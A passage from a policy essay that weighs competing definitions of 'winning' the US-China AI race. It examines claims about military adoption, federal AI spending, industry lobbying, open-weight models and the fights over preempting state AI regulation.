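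It's also doubtful that most of the economic gain goes to the seller. "Ultimately, it is the uses of technology that create economic growth," according to the White House's official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*. The full plan says the main obstacle to getting the benefits is slow adoption, especially in large organisations. If that is right, a hospital gains about as much from a good model whichever country invented it, and the United States could dominate exports while missing much of the gain at home. The United States ranked 24th for AI adoption in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore.

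Defenders of the export strategy can reply that sales fund the next generation of chips and models, so America might later lose its technical lead if it loses the market. That is plausible, but the harm would be gradual and partly reversible. America would lose profits and influence, which is much less severe than the military defeat that Aschenbrenner fears.

Sacks doesn't always judge the race by market share. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard. He responded that bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A leaderboard measures how good a model is rather than how many people use it, so by his own test of a year earlier he would have needed sales or compute figures to show that America was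 losing.

### Faster military adoption

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that an American lead of a few months was "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. The Gulf War fits this account better than Aschenbrenner's, since the coalition's technology was already deployed.

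Under Hegseth's military AI strategy of January 2026, which rests on the same view, the Pentagon now considers moving too slowly a bigger risk than moving imperfectly. The Action Plan similarly calls for the Defense Department to automate more of its routine work and to secure priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that adoption matters, because both AI-assisted drones and quick adaptation have made a difference there. The evidence that China is ahead in adoption is weaker. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones quickly, but its specific example of the Chinese military using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, is in healthcare. Nunn told the June 2025 hearing that China had tested an "AI Commander" that could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and called it the type of tool you would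 want for invading Taiwan. The number of plans does not indicate whether any of them would work.

American forces have practical problems too. Most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. Estes thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into something troops can trust.

Speed can also make that trust harder to earn. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told Nunn he worried more that Chinese leaders would wrongly believe their bet on AI had succeeded than that it would succeed. That mistake, he said, might be a way to "not win a war but get into a war". Nunn agreed that the United States also had to be realistic about what AI could do. An army that adopts AI quickly and trusts it too much could end up weaker than a slower one. Because adoption leaves both sides'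 nuclear weapons in place, it seems more likely to decide a battle over Taiwan than to settle who dominates the world.

### Surveillance and censorship

Many speakers worry less about China having power than about how its government would use it. Republican senator Jim Banks calls AI "a moral race". One version of this concern is about products. Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism". He said that when Anthropic studied models from companies like DeepSeek, the main interventions it found were meant to make the models conform to Party doctrine. Clark's company competes with DeepSeek, but others can check fairly easily whether a chatbot is censored.

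The graver version is about repression. Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that AI police and informers would not refuse as people sometimes do. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence could make his power permanent. He says this concern doesn't depend on American values being the right ones, because a permanent dictatorship could not discover and correct its mistakes as free societies can. China already uses AI to monitor its population, including the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. The claim that better AI would make such a system impossible to overthrow is a guess, but the worry is reasonable.

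It is unclear whether an American win would prevent China's government from using AI to repress its citizens. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of such repression, and concedes that even if no country could overpower the others, each autocracy could still repress its own citizens. A Chinese government in second place might have all the AI it needed for that. The risk of repression is therefore a much better argument for denying China the technology than for simply staying ahead.

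If the danger is that AI lets a few people control everyone else, an American government could also pose it. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He argues that existing law may not be enough, because it would probably be constitutional for the government to record conversations in public places, and AI could transcribe them all and work out each speaker's loyalties. He also lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among those that could abuse AI.

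The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested how far the government accepts such limits. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. Someone who thinks the fastest military wins could fairly object that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. But Congress could set the limits itself, and a member who argues for winning by citing Chinese surveillance has a strong reason to do so.

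### How the finish line changes the policy

A few measures help under any definition of winning. One is increasing the supply of electricity, which several members and witnesses wanted at the June 2025 hearing. Clark said the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. But politicians disagreed about the source. Torres used the race to defend tax credits for clean energy, while the administration's Action Plan a month later gave priority to keeping existing power plants open and adding sources that can run on demand.

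Different definitions of winning lead to opposite policies on selling chips to China. If winning means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip that China buys shortens the American lead during the years that matter most. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. If winning means gaining market share, America wins by selling chips, and Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. If winning means military adoption, chip sales matter mainly when they help the Chinese armed forces, and it is more urgent to improve the Pentagon's own purchasing, networks and training.

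People disagree about safety testing in a similar way. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of "extreme risks" if China dominated AI, and concluded that no company, American or Chinese, should release AGI until it is known to be safe. Sacks sees requiring approval before release as a way to lose the race.

Beall told the committee that Congress would have to decide how capable a model could be before publishing its weights became unacceptable, because China can download them and run the model on chips it already has. The Action Plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become the global standard.

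## Commissions, contractors and the case for federal spending

Congress has a reason to spend money whether winning means building AGI, selling the most chips or equipping the fastest army. More than forty years ago, Americans were already citing a rival's national plan, Japan's, as grounds for federal spending on AI.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems. Its engineers wanted to build computers that could reason by making many logical inferences in parallel. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project to American readers as a threat to the US lead in computing.

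The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, was planning a large computing programme of its own. Its officials had other reasons for wanting one, but the Japanese threat helped them win support for it in Congress, as the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The resulting Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

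Neither country achieved what it had planned. Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone bought them because ordinary computers were improving faster. DARPA had promised a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. The vehicle could follow roads slowly, and DARPA cut back its AI work in the late 1980s. DARPA's spending still paid for useful advances in parallel computing and for robotics research at Carnegie Mellon University that later work on self-driving cars built on.

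Japan's aim was real, Americans overestimated its chances, and the spending did some good anyway. The case is a reason not to treat a government's plan as a forecast. It is much weaker evidence about whether China will fail, since Japan in 1983 had a plan and some prototypes, while Chinese companies already have AI models that people use around the world.

### The National Security Commission on AI

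Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. The other 13 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google, former officials and government scientists. Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". The members from industry knew the technology well, and several of their employers sold computing to the government.

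In their final report in March 2021, the commissioners judged that China was already America's peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They thought China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, a claim about its ability as well as its aim. Speakers who cite the 2030 date often leave out that condition.

| What the commission recommended | What followed |
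|---|---|
| Double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026 | Spending never came close. The whole National Science Foundation (NSF) received $8.75 billion in 2026 |
| Raise Pentagon spending on AI research to $8 billion a year by 2025 | The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was about $1.8 billion |
| Subsidise American chip factories, including a 40 percent tax credit | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion and a 25 percent tax credit |
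| Found a National Technology Foundation | The 2022 act instead authorised a technology directorate inside the NSF |
| Give academic researchers shared computing power and data through a National AI Research Resource | The NSF started a pilot in 2024. Congress had not made it permanent by mid-2026 |

The commission can't take full credit even for the chip subsidies. Congress had authorised them two months before the commission's final report, in the defence act that also contained the National AI Initiative Act. Members then had a reason to fund the subsidies that had little to do with AI, because the pandemic had brought a worldwide chip shortage.

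The table also reflects how Congress spends money. An authorisation creates a programme and sets how much Congress may give it, while an appropriation provides the money. A member can therefore vote to authorise a large sum for competing with China without ever having to fund it. The 2022 act appropriated the chip money at once but mostly just authorised the science money. It authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2027. The administration has asked for $4.0 billion, or 79 percent less, according to the hearing charter for the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

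### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the USCC, Congress's standing commission on China, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Defense Department would also give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

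The case depends heavily on China having a similar programme or being about to start one. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out soon afterwards that the commission had offered very little evidence of this, though some exists. China's top leaders called for the development of "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, have said they want to build AGI. But as Transformer notes, the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and implies broad usefulness across society more than superhuman ability.

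The Chinese government's actions since then are harder to reconcile with a crash programme. Its main AI policy, AI Plus, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in its latest five-year plan it promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state project to build AGI at scale would need to do. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. A secret programme is possible, but a large one would need so many advanced chips that it would be hard to hide.

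The claim dates back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Some people who firmly believe in the contest with China thought the commission's proposal was dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, perhaps by sabotaging the project or escalating the conflict. This objection applies even if China has no AGI programme, since an American one could provoke a government that had not planned to race. A defender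 of the proposal could reply that private companies are building the same thing anyway, and that a government project would at least be better guarded.

Congress has not created the programme. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AGI and other advanced AI. President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. Its stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, not to develop AGI.

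### Is China spending three times as much?

Wang had made his own case for federal money to a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023. He said China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year, according to the House Armed Services Committee's official record, *Man and Machine* (2024). A few minutes later he said that "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". The first statement compares China with the U.S. government, but the second is easily read as comparing the two countries. TIME took it that way, reporting that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools.

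Wang gave no source for the figure in his opening statement, but it fits another estimate he gave at the hearing. He said the Chinese military put 1 to 2 percent of its budget into AI and the Pentagon only 0.1 to 0.2 percent (Defense One, 2023). China's official defence budget that year was about $225 billion, and the Pentagon's request was about $842 billion. At ten times the Pentagon's percentage, the Chinese military would have spent about 2.7 times as much on AI. If that is how Wang reached his figure, it covers only military spending.

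It could also have come from a market forecast. The research firm IDC expected China to spend $14.75 billion on AI in 2023, and a third of that, about $5 billion, is a plausible total for the American government's AI spending at the time. But IDC's forecast covered all buyers in China, including private companies, so it would be a mistake to compare it with one government's budget.

Independent estimates of government spending don't clearly support a threefold gap. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, roughly what the US government was planning to spend. The range is wide because China publishes little about this spending, which could have changed a lot by 2023.

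Wang's American figure is uncertain too. Scharre used an estimate of $5 billion for military AI research in 2020, which was 0.7 percent of the defence budget and several times Wang's share. The estimates probably differ because they define AI differently. A drone that uses image recognition, for example, might be counted as an AI project or as an aircraft. On the higher estimate, the Pentagon was spending at least as much as Wang thought the Chinese military was.

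The best support for Wang comes from Chinese government venture capital, which doesn't appear in research budgets. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman calculated that funds run by China's national and local governments invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages $8 billion a year, and the later years were probably well above the average. Someone who counts these investments as government spending could reach a ratio of three or more, although the governments hope to get the money back.

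Private investment, however, was much higher in the United States than in China in 2023, at $67.2 billion compared with $7.8 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index. So the claim may be true of governments on a generous definition, but it is badly wrong about the two countries as a whole. It also doesn't follow that Washington should match Beijing's spending, because a government whose companies invest this much has less need to spend money on the same things. Military AI is a partial exception, since companies have little reason to build it unless the Pentagon is buying.

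Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, brought up the tenfold difference in budget shares before Wang spoke, and asked the witnesses what investments the country should make. Wang answered with a five-part plan: more AI spending, better military data, more testing, new pilot projects and training for Pentagon staff. His company, Scale AI, prepared data for the government, was building a platform for testing AI models, and ran an AI centre in St. Louis that employed more than 300 people. He described most of this work in the same statement, so the members could see what the company stood to gain.

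### How companies brought the argument to Washington

Wang is one of the main examples in a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge University researcher, with Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu presented much of the study in an article for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The four argue that technology companies used the race with China to promote a wide range of policies, including military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation.

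Testimony, advertisements, policy papers and essays that make the argument can be compared with what the people behind them wanted and received. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the White House's AI plan, citing the country in support of every policy it asked for. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power in *Situational Awareness*, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

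These examples are convincing evidence that companies often use the argument and that it serves their interests, but much weaker evidence that it wins them contracts. Lu notes that Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal during the period when it was warning about China, but the deal dates from 2022, a year before Wang's testimony. Palantir was selling software to the military long before the 2017 plan. To show that the argument won contracts, a researcher would need to compare similar requests made with and without it, including failed ones. The examples also can't show how many companies ask for federal money without mentioning China.

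Lu discloses a potential conflict of interest in the study. Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supported several of the organisations that Lu describes as shaping the Biden administration's thinking on China.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* goes further and calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them the patronage of their own government and possibly others. That may be true, but the race could still be real even if these firms benefit from warning about it.

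Many of the people who make the race argument believe it. Lu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Wang told the subcommittee that the subject was personal, because he had grown up near the Los Alamos laboratory, where his parents worked as physicists. Belief may also explain the financial interest, since people may start or invest in AI companies because they already think the technology will decide which country is strongest. Not all AI founders see China as a threat. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that Elon Musk, who had just launched an AI company, had told members the week before that China was on "Team Humanity", though Gallagher was not persuaded.

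### Research money in 2026

Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Lu for the Transformer article that it was an "open secret" in Washington that any proposal can succeed if its supporters mention China. The fight over research money in 2026 suggests that mentioning China is not always enough.

Witnesses at a House hearing in April 2025 argued that export controls would not be enough without more AI funding, according to Patrick's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China*. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the comfortable lead America held in 2020 had started to narrow significantly by 2024. He wanted Congress to act quickly on legislation, funding and infrastructure, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*.

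Three months later the administration proposed cutting the NSF, a major funder of university computer science, by 54.7 percent. According to the House Science Committee charter, the share of research proposals that win NSF funding would fall from 18 percent to 7 percent, and spending on AI research would fall from its 2025 level to $655.2 million. One of the few increases was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. Its budget would grow by about $16 million, to $27 million.

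Critics of the cuts also used the race argument. The Washington think tank CSIS argued in *FY 2027 Proposed R&D Cuts* (2026) that private capital can't replace public money for basic science, and that the cuts would weaken the country just as China was expanding its own state-backed research. This is a better use of the argument than most because companies are unlikely to pay for basic science. The billions in private spending that weaken Wang's comparison go mostly to products and data centres.

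In July Kratsios announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which until then had no defined budget. He told the House Science Committee that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Scientific American, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledge therefore moves some existing science money to AI. Some of the money is for defense, as the Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to GovConWire. The NSF's share includes $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, built with the Astera Institute.

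The administration could argue that AI will let a smaller budget produce as much science as before, but the cuts would start next year, while Genesis aims to double research productivity over ten years. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy, which takes skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and industry. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, published by Tech Policy Press, sets his argument beside the constraints on science funding. On his view, the US competes poorly if the NSF rejects 93 percent of proposals.

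Congress has so far been more generous to science than the White House. For fiscal year 2026, it gave the NSF 124 percent more than the administration requested, though 3 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The first House bill for 2027 cuts several science agencies, but by far less than the administration wanted. According to AIP, the senior Republicans Tom Cole and Hal Rogers spoke about investing in science and staying ahead of China before a subcommittee approved the bill in April, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Concern about China may have helped limit the cuts, but members' wish to protect grants to universities in their own districts is an equally good explanation.

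In June the House Science Committee also approved its ten AI bills, among them the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents the package as a step towards securing American leadership. The CREATE AI Act would still need an appropriation, like the science half of the 2022 act.

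### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Promoting American open-weight models costs much less than funding research. On September 1, 2026, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act and sent it to the full committee. The bill was on the agenda in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026).

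Its sponsor, Colorado Republican Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), called AI leadership "a race America cannot afford to lose". Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify what stops people from using American open models and develop policies to help those models compete. It would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, security flaws, risks to personal data and help with making weapons. It would then publish its findings, along with a comparison of the cost, capabilities, performance and adoption of foreign and American models.

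The case for the bill is that many American companies already use Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published an investigation based partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Their first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative".

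The committees compared the danger to that posed by Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is reasonable for companies that build a model deep into their products. But a company can run downloaded weights on its own computers, so the model's original developer can't switch them off, and some customers could change models much faster than a phone company can replace its towers. The committees acknowledged that the cases differ but thought AI was worse, because other developers can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

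American companies also want the government to support open models. In July, two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter that Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They wrote that American leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on any single frontier model. Nvidia has an interest in this because it gains customers for its chips when more companies run their own models.

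In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The article cites usage on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects software developers to many models. Open-weight models handled 54 percent of the service's traffic on August 25, mainly because of several Chinese ones. The figure covers only one day on one service, but it fits what the House committees found.

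The newspaper has a point about double standards, at least as Evans describes the bill. The Commerce Department would compare foreign and American models on cost and performance but assess only the foreign ones for risks such as inaccuracy and weak safeguards against misuse. A buyer would learn that a Chinese model sometimes gives dangerous answers without learning whether the American one does too. Testing both would make the warnings more credible and give Congress better evidence about China's AI ability than it usually gets from witnesses.

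The bill would probably do less to help American developers compete on price. The House committees found that state investment funds and subsidised compute were helping Chinese developers sustain heavy losses and charge prices that American developers struggle to match. Evans's summary mentions no money for American developers.

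## The argument against AI regulation

Many Republicans and several large AI companies cite the race with China as a reason to scrap AI rules. They argue that rules slow American companies down, that Chinese companies face no such burden, and that China will therefore take the lead.

### From Facebook to SB 1047

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument as early as April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data. His notes called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones, as Abiri recounts. He also told the senators that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans had to be able to innovate in such features or they would fall behind Chinese competitors.

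By 2023 the argument had moved to AI in general. A leading technology trade group told senators that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Dario Amodei told a Senate panel that pausing American AI development would give the technology's power to adversaries, but in the same testimony he asked for mandatory testing and audits. Speakers who cite China against "regulation" often don't say whether they mean a pause or required testing, though the two impose very different burdens.

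SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, set off the first big fight over regulating frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules would better protect America's edge in AI. Other opponents argued that developers would stop publishing open-weight models for fear of being sued over what others did with them, which would leave open-weight development to China.

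Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His main stated objection was that it regulated models based on their cost and size instead of how people used them, so the China argument may have had little effect on his decision. The prediction about open models has since come half true. Chinese developers did come to dominate open-weight AI, as the House committees found in November 2026, but SB 1047 didn't cause this because it never took effect, though it might have weakened the US position further.

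### Cruz's hearing and OpenAI's request

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which included the line about China overtaking America by 2030, extended the complaint from one bill to state AI laws in general. The company wrote that such laws could bring "burdensome compliance requirements" that weakened national security, and that a patchwork of them risked "undermining America's leadership position". It proposed replacing them with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) for frontier models. A voluntary partnership is a weak substitute for state law because it does not bind companies that would rather not cooperate.

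On May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race". When he announced the hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, shared the aim, saying "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

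In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. In 2025 he told another that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. The change suited his company, but it may also have been sincere, since DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that January and the lead looked smaller than in 2023. When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not regulate AI, Altman said he favoured a single, light federal approach.

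### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Within a week, House Republicans put such a ban into H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like other technology, and criminal laws. Automated decision systems include software that ranks job applicants or sets insurance prices, so the ban covered far more than the frontier models discussed in arguments about China.

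The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Defenders of its ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. They argued that start-ups complying with fifty sets of rules would have to spend money on lawyers that Chinese rivals could spend on engineers. They also argued that a large state like California could set policy for the whole country, because no company wants to build a separate model for one state.

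That is a reasonable argument for a single national rulebook, but H.R. 1 didn't contain one. It would have stopped the states from regulating AI and put no new duties on AI developers, so it made sense mainly to people who thought there should be almost no AI rules.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban. The governors objected to losing the power to protect their own residents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, worried about the ban's effect on a Tennessee law that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. Amodei takes the Chinese threat at least as seriously as Cruz does and accepts the rest of the race argument, but he opposed the ban as a remedy. He wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt because AI could change fundamentally within two years.

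Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Blackburn then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt more laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

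### Preemption after the ban

Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The defence act that Congress passed in December dealt with military AI and left state AI laws in place (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

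By then Trump had acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he described a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. California had the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

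However, a president can't repeal a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated or has given an agency the power to do so. The privacy group EPIC takes this position and has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (November 2026). The order could still make state laws expensive to defend.

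A bipartisan attempt followed in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said she was moved by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. For three years, their draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have put federal duties on frontier developers. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

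American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the argument that consistent national standards reduce fragmentation and help innovation. It also raises the question of where developing a model ends and deploying it begins. The answer would determine which state laws survived, so companies might face several years of litigation in place of fifty sets of state rules.

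The patchwork of state laws also affects frontier models less than its critics suggest. States enacted about a hundred AI measures in 2025, but many concerned subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. By October 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had laws to oversee frontier models. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company that can train a frontier model can probably comply with three similar reporting laws. The complaint is stronger for small companies that use AI in hiring or lending, where state rules differ more, but those companies aren't competing to build AGI.

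### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the China argument held up even a voluntary measure. Trump had invited the heads of the main AI companies to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch him sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. He called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press). He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

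Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the leaked draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Most of it consisted of instructions for federal agencies to strengthen their own defences against AI-assisted hacking. One section set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to a model for up to 90 days, so that they could find and patch weaknesses the model might exploit. The drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

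David Sacks, who had left his White House post, telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly told him the industry feared that the voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, slow American development and give China the lead. Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump gave the race with China as his reason, but it may not have been his only one, since one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation".

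The objection to the order had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a company in the programme would release models later than one outside it, and they cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Mahmood thought America was seven months ahead, so a 90-day review would use up about three of those months if it stopped all of a company's work.

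But early access delays only the public release. The developer's staff can keep using the new model and training the next one, and Chinese companies can't copy a model's answers until they can use it. The more likely harms are lost sales and slower adoption by American businesses. These matter much more to people who think adoption decides the race than to people who think AGI does.

The White House released a version of the order on June 2, twelve days late. By December the administration had gone much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing system for advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Sacks was therefore right that a voluntary system could become mandatory. This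 does not establish whether the change has reduced America's lead, though the episode is probably the best natural test of his warning that anyone will get.

### Safeguards as a way to stay ahead

Some politicians argue the opposite, that America will lose if it doesn't regulate. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI, and argued that Congress should therefore write its own.

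The Senate Banking Committee's hearing of June 2026 looks like a newer example. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties warned that America could lose its edge unless it strengthened "safeguards around artificial intelligence". But most of the safeguards they discussed were limits on selling chips to China, which restrain China more than they restrain OpenAI. Elizabeth Warren came closest to connecting AI's risks with chip exports when she said that Congress could not be a bystander while those risks grew nearer and "millions more American chips are sent to China". Several Republicans also argued that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. The hearing is good evidence that the parties agree on export controls, but only weak evidence that they agree on safety rules.

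Frazier and Rozenshtein make a better version of the reversed argument. Large companies and power grid operators may hesitate to use new models that nobody has checked, and a serious AI-assisted attack would push the White House into hurried, indiscriminate rules. Both would slow America down. There is no quantitative evidence for either effect yet, but the second has plenty of precedent in other industries, where the strictest laws have tended to follow disasters.

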